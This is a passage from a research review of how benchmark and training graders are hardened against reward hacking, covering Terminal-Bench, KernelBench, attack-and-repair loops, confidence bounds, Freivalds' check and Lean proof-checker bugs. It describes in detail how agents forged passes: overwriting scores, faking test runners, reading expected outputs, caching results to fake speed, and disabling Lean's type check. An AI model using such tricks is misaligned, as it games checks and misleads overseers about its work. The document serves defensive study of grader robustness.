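Zeng and colleagues automate the first two steps. They run the reference solution in a throwaway container and note which files differ from an untouched copy. These files, plus others that the tests refer to, form an initial list of outputs. They then grade in a second container, which starts from the untouched copy and receives only the files on the list. If an agent has replaced the command shell or the test program, the replacement is not copied across.

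On Terminal-Bench, separation cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 95.4% to 18.3% when it had the eight hints described earlier. But an attacker that can read the grader's code can look for weaknesses in the checks instead. When the models had the code, separation lowered Opus 5's success rate only from 99.3% to 96.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 82.4% to 89.9%.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers graded each patch in a separate environment during training and removed later changes from the project's history, since these could reveal the fix. A model judge then read the patches that passed, and those it classified as successful hacks earned no reward.

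A list of outputs that is too broad can let an agent replace the tests. In a task to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, Zeng and colleagues' first list included the whole project folder, so an agent could still send its own versions of the tests to the new container. A repair cut the list to the one file that needed fixing and added the grader's own tests.

For the third step, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its own benchmark. In one task, an agent writes a program that simulates fluid flow. As much fluid must leave each region as enters it, and the grader checked this by reading a number that the submitted program itself reported. One 134-line submission evaluated exact solutions printed in the specification instead of simulating the flow, and it always reported an error of zero. It got full marks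 after Liu and colleagues corrected the name of one output field.

They had avoided this mistake in a circuit-layout task, where the grader calculates the wire length from the submitted layout and compares it with the reported length. In the fluid task, recomputing the error would catch an invented number but not this program, because the exact solutions it prints would also pass a real calculation. The grader also needs flows whose solutions the specification doesn't reveal.

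The last step is to tighten the checks. One of Liu and colleagues' graders gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases. There were 13 circuit designs and a program needed only 12 to pass, so one passed even though the grader had proved one of its circuits wrong. A 90% threshold can make sense for numerical agreement, but not when a single failure proves an error. Stricter checks can also reject correct answers, so Zeng and colleagues tell the model that repairs their graders to test what a program does instead of searching its code for text patterns. This gives unanticipated solutions a better chance of passing.

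### A grader that expects hostile code

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) designed the graders in *Multi-step SWE* on the assumption that submitted code may be hostile. Their benchmark has 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which an agent builds on its own earlier code. Grading takes place in a separate container, but the grader has to run the agent's code there to test it, so the code and the grader again end up in the same container.

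The graders deal with this by adding a second boundary inside the container. They rebuild the program from its source code and run it under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs or write the score. They also stop the agent's processes before calculating the score. If the build fails or fewer tests run than expected, the step scores zero, which prevents the empty passes described earlier.

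Zeng, Liu and Lin also attacked early versions of the graders and added a check after each success.

| Task | Forgery | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server | A background process overwrites the score | Step passed | Send the score through a channel that the agent can't write to |
| Java project | A fake test runner reports every test as passed | Step passed | Load the grader's own test runner first |
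| Go programming tools | The program reads the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Run the program without access to those files |
| Web application upgrade | A setting turns off warnings about outdated code | Warning check passed | Capture the warnings inside the running application |
| Encryption library | A function stores its outputs and returns them when an input recurs | 194-fold speedup, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution | Change the input on every timed call |

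They tested each new check against the attack and the reference solutions. These tests don't show whether the check refuses correct work that looks different from the reference. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed whole tasks in only 18.5% of attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model. The reference solutions show that every step is possible, but a low solve rate could mean either that a task is hard or that its grader is too strict. To reduce the risk of overly strict graders, experts compared every instruction with its grader before a task entered the benchmark.

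### The attack-and-repair loop

A repair that stops one forgery can leave others working. In the virtual display task described earlier, agents found three ways to cheat. Checking that the program reporting the screen resolutions is genuine would stop only one of them, so a tester has to attack the grader again after each repair.

Zeng and colleagues automate this with a loop. On Terminal-Bench they ran it with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the ones they later used to test the results. Each round has five stages:

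1. **Attack.** The attacker can read the grader's code and the list of outputs. It gets three attempts to pass without doing the task, and a model judge checks whether a pass is a forgery.
2. **Repair.** The fixer sees the attack, the reference solution and some other correct solutions. It may change the grader, the list of outputs or the agent's environment, but not the task's instructions.
3. **Patch review.** A model rejects the repair if it weakens a real check, hides the tests or demands more precision than the benchmark does.
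4. **Replay.** The repaired grader must accept every solution in a collection of known correct ones, which includes earlier solutions by weaker models.
5. **Fresh solve.** A solver that sees only the original instructions must pass by doing the task. If the loop can replay its solution, it adds it to the collection.

When a repair fails one of the last three stages, the grader stays unchanged, and the fixer receives the reason and can try again. When a repair succeeds, the next attack targets the repaired grader. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds. It stops earlier if all three attacks fail, provided it has accepted at least one repair and no previous attack has scored against the current version.

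The fresh solve can catch mistakes that the replay misses. In one task, the agent writes a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer shortened the list of outputs, and all 11 known solutions still passed. But a fresh solver's correct solution failed because it split the program into two files, one of which wasn't on the list. The fixer added the missing file to the list and kept its new checks against cheating.

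In another task, the attacks changed as the grader improved. The agent has to fix a program that shuts down other programs, called workers. The program should first send each worker a stop request, then force any that keep running to stop. The grader initially read only the log, so the first attack wrote fake shutdown messages there. After a repair made the grader check the actual workers, the next attack rewrote the worker that ignored stop requests so that it obeyed them. Two more attacks replaced the workers with imitations. The fourth repair ran the agent's program under an account that couldn't change the original workers.

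The next three attacks failed, so the loop stopped. By then, the collection of correct solutions had grown from 13 to 16. Zeng and colleagues tested the repaired grader with Claude Opus 5, which could read the grader's code. All three of its attacks failed, whereas all three had succeeded against the original grader and again after separation alone. Its three honest attempts passed every time.

### Terminal-Bench before and after

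The results for all 102 Terminal-Bench tasks are less complete. The table gives Opus 5's success rate per attempt.

| State of the graders | Honest solves | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | Grader-reading attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
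| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation accounts for most of the drop in the success rate of blind and hinted attacks, while the loop accounts for nearly all of the drop for grader-reading attacks. The first two rounds of the loop lowered the grader-reading success rate by 19 points, and the last five lowered it by only 4. With three attempts per task, Opus 5 could still hack 71.6% of the tasks after reading the grader's code and 17.6% without reading it.

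Honest solves fell by only about 6 out of 306 attempts, which could easily be chance. The drop was clearer on SETA, where Opus 5's honest solve rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

Some of these losses may not be false refusals, because Zeng and colleagues counted every pass by an honest attempt without checking whether the answer was right. The original grader may have accepted some honest mistakes that the repaired one rejected. To tell these apart from false refusals, a tester would have to review the answers that passed before the repair and failed afterwards.

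### What each part of the loop contributes

Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed. These are Opus 5's results against the final graders, again per attempt.

| Version of the loop | Honest solves | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | Grader-reading attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Attacker can't read the grader | 93.8% | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% |
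| Fixer can't change the list of outputs | 93.8% | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% |
| No separation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| No patch review | 93.5% | 13.7% | 7.8% | 66.3% |
| No replay | 87.6% | 9.5% | 4.9% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solve | 91.5% | 9.8% | 5.2% | 73.2% |
| None of these three validation stages | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

The best evidence for separating the grader first comes from hinted attacks. Separation alone lowered their success rate to 18.3%, while up to 15 rounds of repair without separation lowered it only from 95.4% to 82.0%.

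Letting the attacker read the code matters almost as much for the final grader-reading rate. An attacker without the code finds fewer weaknesses, so the fixer has less to repair.

Removing all three validation stages cut honest solves to 71.2%. Most of the drop came in the first two rounds, after which the rate was 74.8%. The graders also refused more attacks, but that is expected when a grader refuses more answers of every kind. This version would have looked best to anyone who compared only the attack rates.

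The validation stages overlap, which probably explains why removing one does much less harm than removing all three. Without replay, honest solves fell by 3.6 points. Removing the fresh solve did not change honest solves, although the fresh solve did catch the faulty repair in the image task. Grader-reading attacks succeeded 10 points more often without the fresh solve, for reasons that are unclear.

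Repeating the attacks also seems to help. Zeng and colleagues compared the loop with a one-off repair, in which they gave the fixer up to 15 successful attacks on each separated grader at once. With validation, the one-off repair left 83.3% of grader-reading attacks working and 93.8% of honest attempts passing. Without validation, the figures were 72.5% and 83.0%. The complete loop stopped more attacks than either version, but it cost about $153 for 105 tasks, six times as much as the one-off repair, so some of its advantage may come from the larger budget.

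On the Astropy task, the one-off repair missed a weakness that the loop fixed. Both methods added tests that belonged to the grader, but the one-off repair still compared results with a function that the submitted code could replace. In the loop, the attacker replaced that function after the first repair, so the fixer had to remove the weakness. Against the final graders, Opus 5's grader-reading attacks succeeded all three times after the one-off repair and never after the loop.

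### Benchmarks that need a redesign

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they used coding agents to patch the ten benchmarks that BenchJack had hacked. After one round of patches, almost all the original attacks failed. But when BenchJack audited the patched benchmarks, it found new attacks, and only four patches had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half.

Those four benchmarks were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of patching, fewer than 10% of their tasks were still hackable, and BenchJack could no longer hack any in WebArena or OSWorld. These results are good, but they come from benchmarks where the first patch had already worked well, and they don't show whether the patched graders still accept correct work, because they count only successful attacks.

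SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first patch. Wang and colleagues attribute this to design flaws that patching the code can't fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. The line between design flaws and patchable ones isn't sharp, since the original attack on SWE-bench Pro also exploited a shared environment. But Zeng and colleagues' results support the explanation, because repairs to Terminal-Bench worked much better once they moved the grader to its own container.

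Some tasks need more than separation. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. Inside the container, the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion, so even a stricter grader can't tell the two apart without access to the underlying storage.

### Repairs that refuse correct work

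The clearest case of an overly strict repair comes from an earlier version of Zhong and colleagues' loop, which checked each KernelBench repair only by running the reference solution. One repair blocked the standard method for loading custom code, which the task's instructions show as an example. The reference solution doesn't use that method, so it kept passing, but the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed fell from 98% to zero.

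The loop nearly corrected this by itself. In round 11, a fixer wrote its own test solution using the standard method, saw it fail and narrowed the repair, which brought Gemini's honest solve rate back to 94%. But the tasks shared their repairs, and in the next two rounds the fixer copied the stricter version back from other tasks. Zhong and colleagues finally showed a fixer the honest solutions that had failed and asked it to relax the grader. The honest solve rate returned to 98%, and the attacks they had collected still failed.

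On Terminal-Bench, every repair had to be followed by one fresh solve, yet Gemini's honest solve rate still fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent must fix a program that fits a statistical model. To stop agents from faking the signal that the fitting had finished, a repair compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The comparison also rejected solutions that fixed the program by adding a standard penalty term to the model. A single fresh solve shows that at least one solution still passes, but it is little evidence that other correct solutions do.

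Tests written by language models are a particular risk. The 61.9% defect rate mentioned at the beginning comes from Rajan, who had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known wrong fixes in SWE-bench Verified. When Rajan ran the tests on the reference fixes, 65 of the 105 with a clear result failed, so adding any of those 65 to its task's grader would have made the grader reject the reference fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one expected a function to do the opposite of its documented purpose.

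Rajan also had a model judge whether each test blocked the wrong fix it targeted, then ran the tests to check the model's judgments.

| What the test did | Judge's claims that it blocked the wrong fix |
|---|---|
| Accepted the reference fix and rejected the wrong one | 31 |
| Rejected the reference fix | 14 |
| Accepted both | 16 |
| No clear result | 31 |

The judge was therefore wrong on 30 of the 61 claims that Rajan could check. Discarding tests that reject the reference fix removed one kind of error, but 16 of the remaining 42 claims were still wrong because the tests behind them blocked nothing. In the run without this filter, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but only one had been.

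Some of the repairs in the other runs used the wrong set of incorrect fixes. A later experiment had overwritten the file that held them, so 19 of the 20 fixes the model was trying to block differed from the ones Rajan had confirmed. The program reported no error.

The tester can easily avoid these mistakes by running every new test on both the reference fix and the wrong one. Rajan later applied this rule to 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data and got a working test for 290 of them. The tester should also run the tests on varied correct solutions, as in Zeng and colleagues' replay, to catch any that check for more than the task requires.

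A grader can also be too strict before anyone tries to harden it. Liu and colleagues recorded 28 defects while building and checking the graders for their benchmark, whose tasks include reviving old software that no longer runs. Of these defects, 24 made graders refuse correct answers and two made them accept wrong ones. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. These counts don't show how often the graders were wrong, but a tester who measures the honest solve rate only after a repair could blame the repair for older faults.

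Liu and colleagues found some of these faults by solving each case with the method the specification prescribes and measuring the error. Four tolerances were too strict for that method. The usual check, running the reference implementation through the grader, can miss such faults because the reference and the grader may share assumptions.

Another check was to look for failed answers that agreed with each other. Three models calculated the same foreign-currency amounts, which differed from the reference because it used a scale factor that the specification never defined. But agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right. In another case, four submissions agreed on an area and the reference was still correct. The program that created the test data had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it, while the grader had measured the unrepaired shape.

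## When a grader can be called unbreakable

"Unbreakable" has no agreed definition for graders, and similar labels can require little evidence. Zeng and colleagues' loop can mark a grader as "robust" after three failed attacks. Zhong and colleagues used a similar rule. In one version of their KernelBench experiment, where the attacker couldn't read the code and tasks didn't share repairs, a grader was labeled robust after two rounds. Against that grader, 61% of Claude Opus 4.7's blind attacks and 44% of its hinted ones succeeded, the same rates as before any repair. Gupta and Joshi mention that exact comparison with a reference answer is called unhackable by the developers of the training method PRIME, although a copied answer also matches the reference exactly.

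"Unbreakable" could stand for any of three claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker tried so far has succeeded | A record of the attackers, what they knew and how often they tried | Anything nobody tried |
| A stated attacker succeeds less often than a stated rate | Enough independent attempts by that attacker on the final version of the grader | Other attackers, and successes rarer than that rate |
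| No wrong answer can pass | A proof, and good reason to think that the running program matches it | Mistakes in what the proof assumes |

A perfect mutation score establishes none of them, since VAC had one when D'Erme found another forgery.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an attacker has the same chance p of fooling a grader on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

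p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts would be less than 5%. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Failed attempts, with no success | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 49 | 5.9% |
| 61 | 4.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Three failures are therefore compatible with an attacker that succeeds more often than it fails. They are even weaker evidence of an unbreakable grader when they come at the end of a repair loop, because the loop has many chances to produce three failures in a row. If every repair left the attacker with a 50% chance per attempt, it would fail all three attempts in a given round 12.5% of the time. Over the 14 rounds after the first repair, this would happen at least once about 85% of the time.

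Training is far more likely than a typical test to expose a grader's weakness. If a solver hits a weakness once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 300 attempts would miss it 97% of the time. A training run of 100,000 attempts would hit it about ten times, and training makes each rewarded trick more likely to recur. To be confident that a run of that size would contain no more than one success on average, a tester needs about 300,000 attacks, all of which fail. That is three times the number of attempts in the run. Rajan paid about one cent for each attack that Claude Sonnet 4 proposed. At that price, 300,000 attacks would cost roughly $3,400 for a single grader, not including the cost of running them.

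Testers often reach a large number of attempts by pooling tasks, but the bound then applies only to the average across tasks. Three failed attempts on each of 53 tasks make 159 failures, which gives an upper bound of 1.9% on the average success rate. For any one of the 53 graders, the upper bound is still 63%. A grader that lets half of all attacks through would block all three attempts one time in eight.

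The bound also applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. After Zhong and colleagues hardened 77 Terminal-Bench graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but its success rate when it followed tricks devised by people fell only from 50% to 39%. They argue that this matters less if the test attacker and the solver come from the same generation of models, because the two will tend to think of the same tricks. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a grader may stay in use for several generations of models.

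The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which doesn't hold for an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker can fail 300 times while learning how the grader behaves, then succeed on every later attempt. The 300 failures therefore can't be used to estimate the success rate of later attempts.

### KernelBench after hardening

Results on KernelBench, the benchmark of fast graphics programs, depend heavily on the choice of attacker. In the June 2026 study, Zhong and colleagues tested a hardened grader with 49 blind attacks each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They also ran hinted attacks with both models, including 133 with Gemini. From the eighth round of hardening on, every attack failed. After they relaxed the grader's overly strict checks, it also accepted 92% of Opus's honest attempts.

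For each blind attacker, 49 failures put the success rate below 5.9%. But Zhong and colleagues reran the same attacks against every version of the grader, so no attacker could respond to the repairs. The result shows that old attacks stopped working. The attacker inside the loop, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. All the test attacks targeted one task, matrix multiplication, although the other tasks use the same grading code.

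In October, Zeng and colleagues ran new attacks on the hardened graders of 53 KernelBench tasks, with three attempts per task.

| Attacker | Blind | Hinted | Grader-reading | Tasks hacked after reading the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 81.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9% | 0.6% | 44.0% | 75.5% |

*The first three columns of figures give the share of attempts that succeeded.*

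Every model that could read the code hacked at least three quarters of these graders within three attempts, although the graders look close to unbreakable when judged by blind attacks alone.

The two studies used different repair models, task sets and final graders. The October results therefore don't show that the June grader would fail against an attacker that had read its code. Zhong and colleagues tested their final grader only with attackers that could not see its code, so the question is open.

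Even Gemini's low blind rate of 1.9% obscures a weak grader. All 3 successes in 159 attempts were on the same task, and that task's grader failed every time.

A blind test can also miss large changes in a grader's quality. Before the repair loop, GPT-5.6 Sol's blind success rate was already zero against graders that ran in a separate container, with the timing outside the submitted program's process. When the model could read the grader, the loop cut its success rate from 96.9% to 62.9%, but the blind rate stayed at zero.

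Separation can't protect the whole grader here, because the grader has to run the submitted program to time it. On a task that averages a large array of numbers, the loop's attacker first overwrote the saved reference results, then read them as answers, and then altered the reference program. After repairs stopped all three attacks, the attacker returned correct results during the correctness check and zeros during timing. The next repair checked the timed results too, so the attacker calculated the answer once and returned the stored copy on every later call. The fifth repair changed the input for each timed call. The next three attacks failed, and the loop marked the grader as robust, although by the formula three failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 63%.

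Zeng and colleagues plan to publish their hardened graders. Solvers may then see the code, and the low rates measured with blind solvers will not apply to those that do.

### When attackers miss a fault that exists

In Rajan's test of science tasks, an agent fooled none of 61 graders. By the formula, an attacker of that kind succeeds less than 4.8% of the time on average. But four of those graders accepted altered outputs that were clearly wrong.

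The two findings are compatible because the first concerns how often one attacker succeeds, and the second concerns whether any wrong answer passes. The "0 of 61" result is also limited, because Rajan told the agent not to read the tests or tamper with the grading. A simpler attacker that could read the graders hacked one of 67 science tasks. That task's grader generated its hidden text from a fixed random seed, so the submitted program generated the same text instead of decoding the data it received.

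The third claim can lack a definite meaning. One of the five loose graders that Rajan found accepted a map of magnetic susceptibility even after Rajan multiplied every value by 1.34. Rajan fixed the other four but not this one, because a specialist first has to decide how far a valid method may underestimate the values. Until then, nobody can prove that the grader rejects every wrong answer, because it isn't settled which answers are wrong.

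### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

For some tasks, a grader can come with a mathematical argument that wrong answers fail, however clever the solver is. The best-known example is Freivalds' check for matrix multiplication. The solver receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and submits a matrix C that should equal AB. Recomputing the product by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. The grader instead picks a random vector x, whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether

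A(Bx) = Cx

This takes only about 3n² multiplications, because the grader never multiplies two matrices together. If C is correct, the two sides always match.

If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. In row i, the two sides of the test differ by d times the j-th entry of x, plus terms that depend only on the other entries of x. Whatever those other entries are, at most one of the values 0 and 1 for the j-th entry can make the total zero. A test with a random vector of 0s and 1s therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and twenty independent tests all miss it with probability less than one in a million.

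A small example shows both the guarantee and how to defeat it. With a slash between rows, let

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (2 0 / 1 2), AB = (4 4 / 10 8)

The solver submits C = (5 3 / 10 8), which has two wrong entries in the first row. There are four possible vectors.

| x | Bx | A(Bx) | Cx | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (5, 10) | Refuse |
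| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (3, 8) | Refuse |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 18) | Pass |

Half of the vectors catch the error, as expected from the argument. But if the solver knows that the grader will use (1, 1), it can add any amount to one entry, subtract the same amount from the other entry in the same row, and still pass. For example, replacing the first row with (1004 −996) would also pass. The guarantee holds only if the solver could not predict the vector when it chose C.

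Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, measured what happens without this condition. They use Freivalds' check to verify matrix products behind published hardware benchmarks. They publish the seed that generates the check's random vectors so that readers can repeat it, but a cheat can use the seed to predict the vectors. When they altered a product by 50% of its overall size in a way that those vectors could not detect, the check accepted it.

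Comparing results from several devices did not solve the problem. Alpay and Başaran put the same error into the results of four devices that normally agree to the last bit. The four results still agreed, and all four passed the check.

They fixed this by calculating the vectors from a hash of the submitted product, a digital fingerprint that changes completely if the product changes. A cheat can no longer design an error around a known vector, because changing the product also changes the vector. This caught the error in all four copies, and readers can still repeat the check. A solver could still try many wrong products until the vectors for one of them miss its error. In the worst case for the grader, this would take only about a million tries with 20 vectors of zeros and ones, so this method needs more vectors. If nobody has to repeat the check later, drawing fresh vectors after the solver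 has submitted is simpler.

Computers also round their calculations, so even a correct product rarely matches exactly. Alpay and Başaran therefore allow a difference of up to three times the largest difference they measured for correct products. On one graphics processor, an error of 0.1% of the output in 16-bit arithmetic, or 0.5% in 8-bit arithmetic, could go undetected even when the cheat didn't know the vector. In practice, the check guarantees only that a large error will almost certainly fail, which is weaker than the theorem for exact arithmetic.

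Freivalds' check could replace the correctness test in KernelBench's matrix multiplication task, but it would verify only the product, and KernelBench also rewards speed. A solver could submit a correct product and still inflate its speed score by tampering with the clock or slowing down the reference program.

### What Lean's kernel guarantees

Proof checkers offer a similar guarantee for a much wider range of problems. In Lean, people and AI systems can build a proof by any method, including small programs called tactics. Lean's core, called the kernel, then checks the finished proof, so a faulty tactic should at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement as long as Lean's logic is consistent, the kernel applies that logic correctly and nothing interferes with the check.

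The logic is the safest of these assumptions. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper about verifying a Lean checker in Lean, earlier work proved the logic consistent relative to standard set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. The kernel has a weaker record, at least in Lean 4. Nobody reported a bug that let false proofs through in any release of Lean 3, but Lean 4's developers introduced several such bugs when they extended the kernel, partly to make it faster.

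A solver can also get past Lean without finding a bug in the kernel. One of the two Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks that Rajan's attacker hacked requires a Lean proof. The attacker wrote a tactic that switched off the kernel's type check, and the grader accepted the result.

The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, recommends a tool called comparator against such forgeries and calls it the "gold standard". The tester writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which restricts what the solver's code can reach, and exports the finished proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it checks the data with Lean's kernel and confirms that the proved statement matches the tester's. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, shows that the tester also lists the axioms a proof may use, so a solver can't simply assume the theorem.

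Comparator's guarantee depends on assumptions its developers list on Reservoir, including that the sandbox has no exploitable bugs, the files the tester's statement relies on are trustworthy, and the kernel is correct. The tester must also not have compiled the submission beforehand, since that could have changed the statement file. Turning on nanoda, a separate kernel, relaxes the assumption that the first kernel is correct, because a forgery then has to get past both kernels.

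Some checking tools give less protection. In January 2026, Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) discussed a forged proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had passed one of these, SafeVerify. One user agreed that comparator's approach was safer but thought the forgery had also exposed a bug in how the kernel handles natural numbers.

### Forged proofs in the summer of 2026

That summer, researchers found several bugs that let Lean accept invalid proofs. The most serious allowed a proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from False, so a solver could use such a bug to "prove" anything.

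Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) says the bug added little risk, because an attack required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already fool Lean in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

The next bug did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, which he had produced with AI assistance. According to the account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a gap in how the kernel handles certain nested data types. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

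Nanoda did not have this bug, so running both kernels should have caught the forgery. But nanoda had a different bug at the time, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both bugs. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), therefore advise that anyone who expects malicious proofs should also update nanoda. As with the four devices, a second check gives less protection against someone who can prepare for both checks.

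In August, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed five confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could let a forgery pass comparator if the tester relied on Lean's kernel alone.

A fault outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof appear to have been checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

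AI helped to find or exploit the fault in all three discoveries. A strong solver trained against Lean might find one too, although none of these cases happened in training. The Lean Language Reference recommends comparator only for high-risk uses, such as proof markets and competitions with large rewards, because ordinary users mainly need protection from honest mistakes. Reinforcement learning is arguably also a high-risk use, since it rewards whatever passes. Lean remains an excellent grader for near-misses, because an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger such an obscure bug.

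More independent kernels and more bad proofs to test them with should help. The Lean Kernel Arena compares proof checkers by how many valid proofs they accept and how many invalid ones they reject. Its *sonanoda* page describes an experimental checker that rejects all 49 invalid proofs and accepts 100 of 102 valid ones, but its developers warn against using it in production. Rejecting all 49 prepared forgeries supports only the first of the three claims, and the formula can't be used to turn this result into a rate because the forgeries are not a random sample.

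*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager about a future forgery, a flawed proof of a significant result that passes comparator and withstands at least 48 hours of attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A correct proof can still prove the wrong statement. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 gives 0. A task that asks for two different natural numbers with a − b = 0 has no solution in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean will accept a proof that uses a = 2 and b = 3. Conversely, the rule that (a − b) + b equals a holds in ordinary arithmetic, but it can't be proved in Lean for all natural numbers because it fails for those same values.

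Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks of formal proofs. Some faults make a task too easy, and others make it impossible. The auditors proved only 398 of these mechanically, about 8%, so the total depends largely on less certain methods.

The risk grows when a model also writes the formal statement. In another system Gupta and Joshi describe, a program translates an answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers this system accepts are correct. The grader as a whole wrongly accepts the other 15.5%, even if the kernel never makes a mistake.

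### A proved model and a faulty program

A developer can also prove that the grader itself is correct, but the proof may describe a simplified model instead of the program that runs. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) gives an unusually detailed example. Its system, CertiBlock, tidies up programs written in Scratch, a language for children. An optimizer proposes a change, and a checker, acting as the grader, accepts it only if the player would notice no difference.

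A program may move a character to the centre of the screen and then immediately move it somewhere else. The first move is unnecessary if nothing can observe the character between the two moves. Si and Zhang proved a general version of this rule in Lean, but they wrote the working checker separately in Python. The checker has 9,921 lines and handles six kinds of change.

All 274 tests of the individual kinds passed. An independent audit then found eight false acceptances and confirmed each by running the programs in Scratch. In one, the checker let the optimizer delete an unused costume, which renumbered the costumes after it and changed a number that another character was displaying on the screen. The tests had covered deleting costumes, but not when another character reads a costume's number.

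Six of the eight false acceptances involved kinds of change for which Si and Zhang had no machine-checked theorem. The other two involved removing unnecessary visual changes, which the Lean proof does cover. The theorem is correct, but it requires that nothing observes the character between the two changes, and the Python code missed some ways the character could be observed.

After repairing the checker, Si and Zhang gave it 4,278 altered changes, and it accepted none. If these were independent attempts by one attacker, the success rate would be below 0.07%. But each altered change contained an extra edit that the rules forbid, such as a deleted block or a different number, so the test covered the part of the checker that detects extra edits. The eight earlier faults were in a different part, which decides whether a permitted edit is visible to the player.

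Other tests partly fill that gap. Si and Zhang ran the real Scratch software before and after every accepted change in their 300 sample projects. They found no difference in behaviour, though they could not decide six cases because the programs did not behave the same way twice. They say that nobody has yet proved the Python checker equivalent to the Lean model. Their guarantee also assumes that the model describes Scratch correctly.

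Running the proved code directly would remove the gap between model and program, but the code would still depend on other software. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* (2026) reports on lean-zip, a program for compressed files that comes with a proof of correctness in Lean. Automated testing found a fault in its archive parser that an attacker could use to stop the program from working. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs to run. A crafted 156-byte file could trigger the memory error, which affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.
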